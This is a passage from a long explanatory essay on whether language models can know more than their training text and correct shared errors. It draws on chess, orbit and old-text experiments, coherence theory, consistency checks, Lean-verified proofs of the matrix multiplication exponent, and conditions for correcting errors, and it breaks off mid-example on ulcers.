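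A probe could still pass by detecting what a careful expert would conclude from the measurements. To distinguish that conclusion from the truth, the test would need to include some measurements that would mislead the expert but that the model could identify as misleading from the rest of its data.

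## Can a model know more than the people whose text it learned from?

A probe can find only what a model has already computed, so it helps little with an error that everyone shares unless the model has worked out the truth. A model trained on people's writing can outdo every one of the writers by averaging out their mistakes, or by combining facts that no single writer had put together. It might also learn how some part of the world works, and so answer questions nobody has written about. Forming an idea that was new to everyone whose text it had read, as general relativity would have been in 1911, would be harder still.

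### Averaging out errors

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on records of chess games from the website Lichess. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The models learned to predict the next move from the text of the game so far, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

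The first two models reached a rating of about 1500. On scales of this kind, a player rated 500 above an opponent can expect to win more than 90% of the points in their games. So the first model was far better than anyone it had learned from.

It played this well only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks its less probable options. At temperature *T*, the model raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position. The other 60% either spread evenly over six different blunders or all make the same one. A model that has learned these percentages perfectly will play the best move this often:

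| Temperature | Six different blunders | One shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the model in effect imitates a randomly chosen player at every move. Its expected result is the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's. At a temperature close to 0, it always plays the most popular move, which amounts to a vote among the players. The vote helps for the same reason as in Condorcet's jury theorem, but it fails when the players share the same blunder.

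The improvement came largely from a few critical moments. According to the chess program Stockfish, lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing sensibly until they make one serious mistake.

After about 15 moves, nearly every game reaches a position that no other game in the collection has reached, so the vote isn't literal. The model must have learned to treat similar positions alike, so that players who never faced the same board could still offset each other's mistakes.

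The third model did not play better than the 1500-rated players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. Better players also chose more similar moves in positions that occurred often enough to compare, so there was less disagreement for a vote to resolve. The theory predicts this, but three models are too few to confirm the explanation. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

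### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of improvement *skill denoising* and describes two others. In *skill selection*, a model answers each question as the people who know that subject would. In *skill generalization*, it answers a question that none of its sources could have answered alone.

The researchers tested all three in an invented world of people, places and occupations. They simulated experts who each held some true and some false beliefs about this world, then trained a language model on paragraphs the experts produced. When each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts, but their errors were scattered, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

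Selection works even when non-experts share a misconception, provided that people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor the reverse. On an even mixture of questions, each is right 60% of the time. If each writes half the text on both subjects, a model that reproduces their answers in proportion is also right 60% of the time. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model is right 78% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can beat two writers, *a* and *b*, only if the average over all questions of

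(*a*'s accuracy − *b*'s accuracy) × (*a*'s share of the text − *b*'s share)

is greater than zero. In other words, whoever knows more about a question must also tend to write more about it. When this condition held strongly, and there were enough experts, the model was almost always right even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

The condition often holds on the open web, but not always. The sellers of a quack remedy may write far more about it than doctors do. Even when it holds, the condition doesn't help if the specialists are wrong, as they were about the cause of ulcers in 1980.

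Generalization is closer to discovery. Suppose one author records that an inventor was born in a particular town, and another, who has never heard of the inventor, records which river the town lies on. A model that has learned both facts could identify the river that flows through the inventor's birthplace, although neither author could. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on separate facts like these and on 80,000 two-step answers, each within a single expert's knowledge. The model then correctly answered 34% of new questions that required combining two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. It answered more than 60% correctly when it wrote out the intermediate step, such as the town in the example above.

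The model had learned nearly all the individual facts but had difficulty combining them. Writing down the town splits the hard question into two easy ones. This suggests that a model's training text may support many conclusions that the model won't produce unless someone asks it to reason towards them.

Nobody has asserted a conclusion of this kind, so it isn't a report of consensus. It can still be wrong if either fact is wrong. If two facts each have an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 81%. With five such facts, the chance that all are true is 59%.

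### Learning how the world works

Joining two facts extends a model's knowledge by one step. A *world model*, an internal representation of the state of things and how it changes, would let a model work out indefinitely many facts. The record of a chess game, for example, lists only moves, but a player who keeps track of the state, which is the position of the pieces, can answer any question about it.

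Text can contain enough information to reconstruct a state of affairs that no author describes. Driving times between a few hundred pairs of towns are enough to draw a rough map of a country, even if each author reported only one journey. A reader can then use the map to correct a badly mistaken driving time, because it won't fit with the others. So a system with a good world model could reject a false statement that it had never seen anyone contradict.

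There is some evidence that language models learn representations like this. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark in which a map of the world emerged from a language model's internal numbers. Zhang and colleagues' chess models are also evidence, since playing at a 1500 rating is difficult without some representation of where the pieces are. The models' internal activity distinguished positions that one side had already won from those still undecided.

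In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test how a model generalizes from a small amount of new data. They avoid probes because probes can't show that a model uses the information they detect. One of their tests used Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model on a few labelled games, and had it label others. A model that generalizes based on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board by different moves.

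A transformer was first trained to predict moves in 20 million Othello games, and its most probable next move was legal about 90% of the time or more. But in this test, it gave matching labels to games with the same board position no more often than a transformer not trained on Othello, and it was worse at distinguishing games with different positions.

When Vafa and colleagues trained another network to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places. But the legal moves on its mistaken board were often exactly those on the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to predict moves, which it was originally trained to do, and that didn't require knowing where every disc was.

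### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment is about planets. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also explains falling apples and the tides. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn about this force.

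In one study, researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each a long list of positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small sample of the forces acting on the planets and had it predict the rest. If the network had been using Newton's law to predict the orbits, it should have done this easily, but its predictions were poor.

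The researchers also searched for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. A search like this always returns some formula, so the strange expressions mean little on their own. But the search was not at fault, because it recovered Newton's law from a network that had received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly.

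Liu and colleagues found that the network failed partly because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud in its internal representation. As a result, the network couldn't measure distances well enough to learn a law that depends on them.

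The follow-up gave the network ordinary numbers instead and added some random noise in training to stop small errors from building up. The network then learned Kepler's description. When it received the last 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only the last two positions, probes could read the force almost perfectly and the dimensions less well.

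This shows that a transformer can represent Newton's force, but not that it would discover it unaided. For short time steps, the rules of motion give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that sees only two positions must therefore compute something very close to the acceleration to predict the third. In this simulation, the acceleration and the force were the same. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they already knew Newton's laws, and they also knew which quantity to probe for. The network never wrote out a law. Every simulated planet orbited the same sun, so the network could not have learned how gravity depends on mass.

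The network with the longer window also predicted orbits more accurately. Training that rewards only prediction would have favored Kepler's method over Newton's, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. Similarly, a language model could predict everything people write about a subject without learning how the subject works, if some easier method predicts the writing equally well.

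### Models that have read only old text

All these experiments use artificial worlds or games. Several groups have tried a more direct test, training models only on text from before a certain date and checking whether they can predict what people found out later. The training text can't include later corrections of its errors, so such a model is the nearest practical equivalent to one trained on the medicine of 1980.

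*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents the largest of these models, trained on English books, newspapers, patents and court cases from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which learned mainly from books in Harvard's library. The paper also compares several old-text models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

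| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Corpus | ARC-Easy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 56% |

Qwen3-4B, a modern model not much larger than GPT-1900, scored 77%. The comparison is a little unfair, since some of the questions assume modern knowledge. To measure this effect, Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web pages. Talkie did worse than its twin on the usual tests, but removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. The researchers suspect that errors in scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest.

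Talkie's most surprising success was in computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. The researchers showed it a few short Python programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved some of them, although every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. One prompt included a program that encoded a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which required recognising that decoding reverses encoding.

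Physics was much harder. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes how the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 to see if it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. Hla told it about observations that the physics of 1900 couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model occasionally came close to a modern idea, once suggesting that light breaks up into many independent pulses. But it didn't develop the suggestion, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics without making sense of the observations.

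Hla also used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason about such puzzles. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, which describes one version, reports that it had a physics score of 0.58 and that a later version did better.

Even a success here would need careful interpretation, because the experimenter chose the puzzles. A physicist in 1900 had hundreds of unexplained results and didn't know that the photoelectric effect would matter more than most. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift, which dates from after 1900 and contains much of the idea the model was supposed to discover.

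### How later text leaks in

These tests are valid only if the model has learned nothing from after its cutoff, which is hard to ensure. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his laws, but misdated two. 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

Later text can get into historical training data when library catalogues give documents the wrong date. Scanned books also include stamps, catalogue entries and notes that librarians added long after publication, and one model trained on text from 19th-century London learned to write "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues use a set of rules to remove such additions but acknowledge that some probably remain. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter replacement for the standard version of GPT-1900, reports that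 the standard version also contained some later text.

Post-training can let in more knowledge from after the cutoff, because the examples and ratings come from people who know what happened later and models trained on later text. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues required every answer in the training examples to use only words from a particular passage written before 1914, apart from common words such as "the" and "this". A modern model still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, but people checked them for later knowledge.

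Even a few hundred misdated pages on curved space in the training corpus could let a model pass a discovery test by remembering the answer. Souly and colleagues needed about that many documents to poison a model. Researchers can reduce the risk of a leak by searching the corpus for the discovery's vocabulary and by checking whether the model knows unrelated facts from the same years.

### Could a model have discovered general relativity?

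In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test for artificial general intelligence. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

A month earlier, Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, had argued that a language model could not do it. Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind, relies on the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case to predict a result, and induction derives a rule from many cases and results. Abduction begins with a surprising result and proposes something that would explain it. The argument then runs as follows:

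1. Einstein did not reach general relativity by induction, because there was almost nothing for it to work on. Newton's theory fitted the observations extremely well. The one known exception was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet.
2. He did not reach its basic principles by deduction, because deduction has to start from principles.
3. He therefore needed abduction. He imagined a person falling from a roof, realised that the person would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent.
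4. He did this by simulating a physical experience. A language model handles words without any such experience, so it cannot make the same leap.

Zahavy allows that a modern model could do much of the remaining work. Given Einstein's principles, it could plausibly derive the equations. It might also have caught the mistake that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to abandon a nearly correct theory in 1913, and it could have noticed that Newton's absolute time conflicted with the accepted theory of light. Zahavy limits the claim to inventing new principles in the physical sciences, and proposes as a remedy giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can intervene.

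The first step understates the evidence available in 1911. Experiments had shown that an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration, to within about one part in a billion. This result doesn't contradict Newton's theory, but the theory doesn't explain it. It would have been an excellent starting point for a system that looked for unexplained coincidences and not just prediction errors.

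The fourth step is the weakest. Einstein's use of physical imagination does not show that it was the only way to reach the idea. People had been writing about falling, swinging and riding in lifts long before 1911, and the key observation, that a falling person feels no weight, can be stated in one sentence. A model might reach the idea by combining descriptions of falling with the known equality of inertial and gravitational mass. This would be like combining facts from two experts, but much harder. Many current models also learn from images and video.

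Zahavy cites the orbit experiment as evidence that networks learn shortcuts instead of laws. The follow-up traced part of that failure to how the network received its data, so the experiment is weak evidence for a general limit on language models. It does support Zahavy on the narrower point that training does not push a network towards a deeper theory once its predictions are good.

Models can perform a more modest kind of abduction. A doctor who infers a disease from symptoms reasons from a result to a case, as ChatGPT did when it identified the condition that 17 doctors had missed. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model can now research open historical problems from beginning to end, forming hypotheses and making new discoveries. But explanations in history and medicine usually draw on familiar kinds of cause, such as a known disease or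 a forged letter, whereas general relativity required a new kind of cause, the curvature of space and time.

Mathematics provides evidence closer to what Zahavy has in mind, although the argument doesn't extend to it. In May 2026, an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, considers the refutation a real conceptual advance that introduced small new abstractions but still drew together ideas already in the literature.

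The failures of the old-text models do little to support Zahavy. GPT-1900 answers only 37% of school science questions correctly, so its inability to invent quantum mechanics isn't evidence of what a capable model could do. Its corpus was less than half a percent of the size of the 5.9 trillion tokens used to train Olmo 3, and even talkie's was under 5%. A strong modern model can't take the 1911 test either, because its training data includes Einstein's work.

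Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a larger old-text model about as capable as the first version of ChatGPT. That is still far behind current models, and the supply of text from before 1911 is limited. Researchers could learn more from such models by testing them on many discoveries of varying difficulty instead of one of the hardest ever made. Levine and colleagues suggest the helicopter, xerography and Turing's theory of computation, which all came after talkie's cutoff. If a model anticipated a third of 100 later findings, including some that contradicted the textbooks in its training data, that would be much better evidence than a single success or failure on relativity.

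A model that proposed general relativity from the text of 1911 could have supported it with one strong piece of evidence, the published measurements of Mercury's orbit. The theory explains the orbit's drift without a hidden planet. It also predicts how far the sun bends starlight, but no text of 1911 contained a measurement of that. To measure it, astronomers had to photograph the stars around the sun during an eclipse, which they did in 1919.

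## Can checks for consistency and proof correct a consensus?

If a system had proposed general relativity in 1911 and had no eclipse to photograph, it could have checked only how well the theory fitted the rest of what it knew. Philosophers call this fit *coherence*. If coherence is evidence of truth, a model could use it to find errors in its training text without running an experiment.

### Witnesses who agree

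*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two old objections to relying on coherence. A set of beliefs can fit together without any contact with the world, like the events of a well-plotted novel. Many coherent sets also contradict each other, so they can't all be true.

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described a case in which coherence clearly helps. Several rather unreliable witnesses tell the same story without having spoken to each other. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely suspects, and each witness has a 10% chance of having seen the culprit and otherwise names a suspect at random. If one witness names John, the probability that John did it is 10%. It rises to 93% if two name him and 99.9% if three do, because witnesses who are guessing would hardly ever pick the same innocent person.

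Lewis thought this worked only if each report had some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independent agreement was enough, even among witnesses with no credibility at all. Michael Huemer and Olsson later proved that Lewis was right, given the usual definition of independence. A report with no credibility has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the product of any number of 1s is 1. If two witnesses who always guess both name John, the probability that he is guilty stays at 0.1%. Huemer has since rejected the definitions behind this proof. Under his new definitions, agreement between individually worthless reports can count as evidence, but nobody has shown that it must.

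### Why no measure of coherence guarantees truth

Even when witnesses are independent and somewhat credible, a more coherent set of reports may be less likely to be true than a less coherent one. Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence, one of many that philosophers have proposed, divides the probability that two claims are both true by what that probability would be if the claims were unrelated. If two witnesses name the same person, this measure is 1,000 when there are 1,000 suspects and 2 when there are only two.

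| Chance that each witness saw the culprit | Two witnesses agree on one of 1,000 suspects | Two witnesses agree on one of two suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% likely to be right | 60% likely to be right |
| 0.1% | 0.4% likely to be right | 50% likely to be right |

The more striking agreement is more likely than the other to be right if the witnesses are the better ones, but much less likely if they are the worse ones. Olsson proved in 2005 that every measure has this problem if it ever scores two cases of complete agreement differently. At some level of witness reliability, the lower-scoring case is more probable.

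Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had reached a similar result in 2003 while also holding fixed the prior probability that all the claims were true. Their proof compares two sets of three claims, each from a different source. Suppose the claims in the first set have a 10% chance of all being true, a 20% chance that exactly two are, and a 70% chance that none is. The claims in the second set have a 10% chance of all being true and a 90% chance that exactly one is. If each source is twice as likely to make its claim when the claim is true, the first set has a 35% chance of being entirely true and the second 31%. If each source is ten times as likely to do so, the chances are 83% and 92%. A measure of coherence based only on the claims ranks the two sets the same way however reliable the sources are, so its ranking will be wrong for some sources.

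Coherence remains a useful rule of thumb. When sources are independent and each is somewhat credible, agreement between them always raises the probability of what they agree on. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually went with higher probability, for almost all the established measures of coherence. But the sources in a corpus are often not independent. The medical writing of 1980 was highly coherent, partly because its authors had learned from each other.

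### What a contradiction reveals

Incoherence is more informative, since two claims that contradict each other cannot both be true. Suppose a reader in 1980 holds two beliefs:

- Bacteria cannot live in stomach acid.
- The bacteria in a set of stomach samples were living in the stomach.

The reader is 80% confident in each of two beliefs, and then notices that they conflict. Before noticing, the reader gave a 16% probability to only the first belief being true, 16% to only the second, and 4% to neither. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives about 44%, 44% and 11%. The reader now knows that at least one belief is false but has no reason to give up one rather than the other.

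A reader who starts with different levels of confidence can do worse. If the textbooks have made the reader 95% sure of the first belief, which is false, and the samples only 60% sure of the second, which is true, the same calculation lowers the first to 88% and the second to 7%. The reader has almost abandoned the true belief despite following the rules of probability exactly.

It is also easy to remove the conflict by adding a belief. In an example from Olsson's entry, one person says that Tweety is a bird and another says that Tweety can't fly. These reports fit together badly until a third person says that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, the reader of 1980 could decide that somebody had contaminated the samples. A model rewarded for coherence could learn to invent such explanations.

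### Asking the same model again

The simplest consistency check on a model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. This method, called self-consistency, can improve accuracy because a model that makes a reasoning error on one attempt may not repeat it on the next. Vardi and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* that an answer can be stable without being correct. On a yes-or-no question, as in Condorcet's theorem, repetition helps only if the model is right more than half the time. If it gives a popular falsehood 80% of the time, the falsehood will be the most common of eleven answers 99% of the time. In Liu's tests on hard competition problems, even 32 attempts by one model did much worse than a vote among four different models.

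Vardi and Sedoc propose a more demanding test for recommendations. After repeating a question, they change the order of the options or the wording, then make the situation more specific, and finally move to related situations. They tried this on 100 choices between two options. For all seven models, the recommendations that survived more of these changes tended to be those on which people agreed more, although the link was not statistically significant for one model. This is reassuring for advice about matters with no right answer, but it also suggests that a popular misconception would pass the test easily.

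### Training on the answers that fit together best

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used consistency to train models instead of only to choose between their answers. They began with a list of claims and no information about which were true, then searched for the set of "true" and "false" labels with the highest score on

*α* × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

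where *α* sets the balance between the two parts. To measure mutual predictability, they showed a pretrained model all the labelled claims except one and recorded the probability it gave to the missing label. They did this for every claim and added up the logarithms. A contradiction might be two different answers to one question, both labelled true. Without the penalty for contradictions, labelling every claim "true" would score well, because each label would be easy to predict from the others.

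There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search works step by step:

1. Give a few claims, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model predicts from the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, change the conflicting labels to whichever permitted combination scores best.
4. Keep the result if the total score has risen. If it has fallen, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

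The researchers then trained the model on the labels. It judged answers to TruthfulQA and to school mathematics problems about as accurately as a model trained on the correct labels. Another test was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. The method was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people, so its accuracy was not limited by that of human labellers.

The result on TruthfulQA is encouraging because the questions are about popular misconceptions and nobody told the model which answers were true. But people had already corrected those misconceptions in print, and the style of many answers suggests whether they are true. The model could have succeeded by separating answers that sound like a reference book from those that don't.

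Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method should fail. They counted the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance. The method finds whichever distinction the pretrained model picks up most easily, and few readers would judge poems by whether they mention the sun. For a model trained on a corpus from 1980, the easiest distinction between medical claims might well be whether the textbooks accepted them. Labels based on the textbooks would be easy to predict from each other and would contain few contradictions, much like the false but consistent rules in Krestnikov's mathematics experiments.

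*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how such methods can work without outside information. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole set, measured in bits, so each extra bit doubles the probability. The paper proves that a pretrained model gives the best guarantee of accuracy when it closely approximates whatever process produces the correct answers. The information therefore comes from pretraining, and the search for coherence only extracts it. If pretraining on text from 1980 makes the accepted answers about ulcers 20 bits more coherent than the true ones, the model assigns the accepted set about a million times the probability of the true set.

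### Probabilities that obey the rules

Forecasts allow stricter checks because probabilities have exact rules. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 40% chance has made a mistake, since the two should add up to 100%. Someone who bought bets at those odds would pay 70p for a bet on rain and 40p for a bet on no rain, each paying £1 if it won. They would spend £1.10 and get back £1 whatever the weather.

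Another rule is that forecasters should not be able to predict which way more thought will move their forecasts. If they expect it to raise a 70% forecast to 80%, the forecast should already be higher. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a test of this rule for language models. The test records a model's probability before and after reasoning and checks whether the first number predicts the direction of the change. With confirmation bias, reasoning tends to strengthen the model's initial judgment. Models with more of this bias also made worse forecasts.

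A forecaster can satisfy every consistency rule without knowing anything about the outcomes. Suppose a system treats every yes-or-no question as an independent coin toss and never changes its forecasts. Its probabilities always add up, and nobody can predict its revisions because it makes none. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is 0.25, where lower is better. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports scores between 0.20 and 0.27 for the models and 0.15 for a crowd of people, so some models did worse than the coin-tosser. The probe of Burns and colleagues could likewise be consistent without tracking truth.

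In the same work, rewarding models for accurate forecasts also made their answers more consistent, but rewarding consistency did not make their forecasts more accurate. One would expect this if true beliefs have to be consistent with each other but false beliefs can be consistent too.

### Proof and the proof checker

A contradiction shows which belief is false if everything else involved is certain. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians assume a claim, derive something they have already shown to be impossible, and conclude that the claim is false. But it is hard to know that every step is valid. Readers ordinarily trust the author and the few specialists who have checked the proof, so they are still relying on testimony.

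Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, removes most of this dependence. An author states a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a program called a kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. The kernel applies the same check whether the author is a famous mathematician, a stranger or a language model.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ multiplications to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices reduces the number of multiplications to about *n*^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of *n* that any method can approach. It can't be less than 2,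 because the answer contains *n*² numbers.

By 2026, researchers had lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.371, but nobody had proved that ω was greater than 2. Many expected it to be exactly 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) traces this expectation to a feeling about how the world ought to be. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2, although he knew of no strong argument for it.

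In autumn 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how this happened in two stages. A preprint in early October established that ω is at most 9/4, and human researchers soon proved this again by other routes. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an explicit method that can reach any exponent above

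(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/*c*)

for every whole number *c* from 2 upwards. When *c* is 10, this is 2.367, already below the old record. When *c* is 100 it is 2.261, and when *c* is 1,000 it is 2.251. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, also gave an explicit algorithm. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed that this kind of argument cannot produce a bound lower than 9/4. That left open whether some entirely different method could do better.

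On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that none can. It starts by assuming that a faster method exists. Maier explains that such a method could be used to repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether all the items in a list are different. Eventually the networks would be smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such method exists. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the paper's bound implies at least 2.8 million multiplications or divisions, although the answer has only a million entries.

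OpenAI also stated and proved in Lean that the exponent is 9/4. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of this proof. Two separately written checkers accepted all 95,910 declarations in the proof and found no gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

### What still requires trust

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. A mistaken definition could produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) raised this problem after OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on 6 October. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

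This is fairly easy to check for ω. Maier found the formal statement short and readable. It counts additions, subtractions and multiplications, and defines the exponent in the usual way. It leaves out division, which the paper allows, but Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. It also leaves out the paper's bound for matrices of a particular size, such as the figure of 2.8 million.

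The errors in OpenAI's October release show why formal checking is worth the effort. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and Leech and colleagues report that 14 others needed repairs. According to Maier, a sign error led to the withdrawals, and none of the three papers had a formal proof. Aaronson now assumes that any proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is evidence against it. He is trusting a speaker with a good record, as Hume recommended, but checkers that don't rely on anyone's word helped establish that record.

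### Why few subjects allow this

A system that reported the consensus on ω would have answered 2, or perhaps that most experts expected 2. OpenAI's system could depart from this answer because the validity of its proof didn't depend on expert opinion. Everyone also agreed on what the question meant and which axioms to use. The experts had only a hunch, so they could accept the proof without rejecting anything they had established. And a model can attempt a proof thousands of times at little risk, because the checker discards the failures.

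Checking for consistency alone would not have been enough, because before November the belief that ω was 2 contradicted nothing that anyone had proved. The contradiction appeared only after a long chain of new mathematics, and it settled the question because every other part of the argument had been proved.

In most subjects, the premises come from observation or testimony, and a proof can't be more reliable than its premises. A doctor in 1980 could have written the following argument in Lean:

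1. If a condition improves when stomach acid is reduced, acid is its underlying cause.
2. Ulcers improve when stomach acid is reduced.
3. Therefore acid is the underlying cause of ulcers.

Lean would have accepted the proof, because the conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise is true, since drugs that reduce acid help ulcers heal. The first is false, but no rule of logic shows that.

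Some other subjects allow part of the checking that is possible in mathematics. Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what users need. A checker could confirm that a tax bill follows from the published rates and the income on the form, but it could not find income the taxpayer left out.

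## What do experiments and observed outcomes add?

To find an error that everyone shares, a system needs information that doesn't come from the people who made the error and that would be different if the facts were different. Similarly, an inspector looking for income that a taxpayer left off a form has to check another source, such as a bank statement.

### Inherited and live answerability

Reynolds calls an output "answerable" to a fact if a mismatch between the two can affect what a system produces or whether people keep accepting it. Some of this influence is inherited. Chemists have spent generations finding and discarding bad measurements, and their writing reflects those corrections, so a model trained on it benefits from their checks. Answerability is live when a new mismatch can still change the answer.

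In the earlier example of a sample said to contain 3.2 mg of lead, only measuring the sample now gives a result that depends on its current state. A figure copied from yesterday's database depends on the sample and the instrument as they were yesterday, so it misses any change since then.

A live connection to the facts is not always enough to correct a mistake. Reynolds gives five conditions for "corrective control", the ability to detect and repair a new error. For the lead sample they are:

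1. Target access: the amount of lead affects something the system receives, such as an instrument reading.
2. Detectability: the system can register that its claim and the reading differ.
3. Independence: the check doesn't simply repeat the error that produced the claim.
4. Attribution: the mismatch is specific enough to show what needs to change.
5. Uptake: the system can change the claim in time, and for the better.

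In one of Reynolds's examples, a monitor correctly signals that a thermometer has drifted, but everyone ignores the alarm, so only uptake is missing. If a chatbot corrects itself when a user shows it a reading, the uptake lasts only for that conversation, because the next user gets the same model as before.

On this account, a tool should help only with questions that need the information it supplies. A search engine should help a medical chatbot with questions that published guidelines answer, but not with a question about one patient's blood pressure today. A blood pressure monitor should help with the question about the patient but not with the others. Reynolds proposes an experiment along these lines, and accepts that it would count against the theory if search helped equally with both kinds of question.

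### Observation and intervention

Accurate, up-to-date observations may still not show what causes what. Suppose doctors examine 1,000 people for stomach ulcers and for a kind of bacteria:

| | Ulcer | No ulcer |
|---|---|---|
| **Bacteria** | 80 | 420 |
| **No bacteria** | 20 | 480 |

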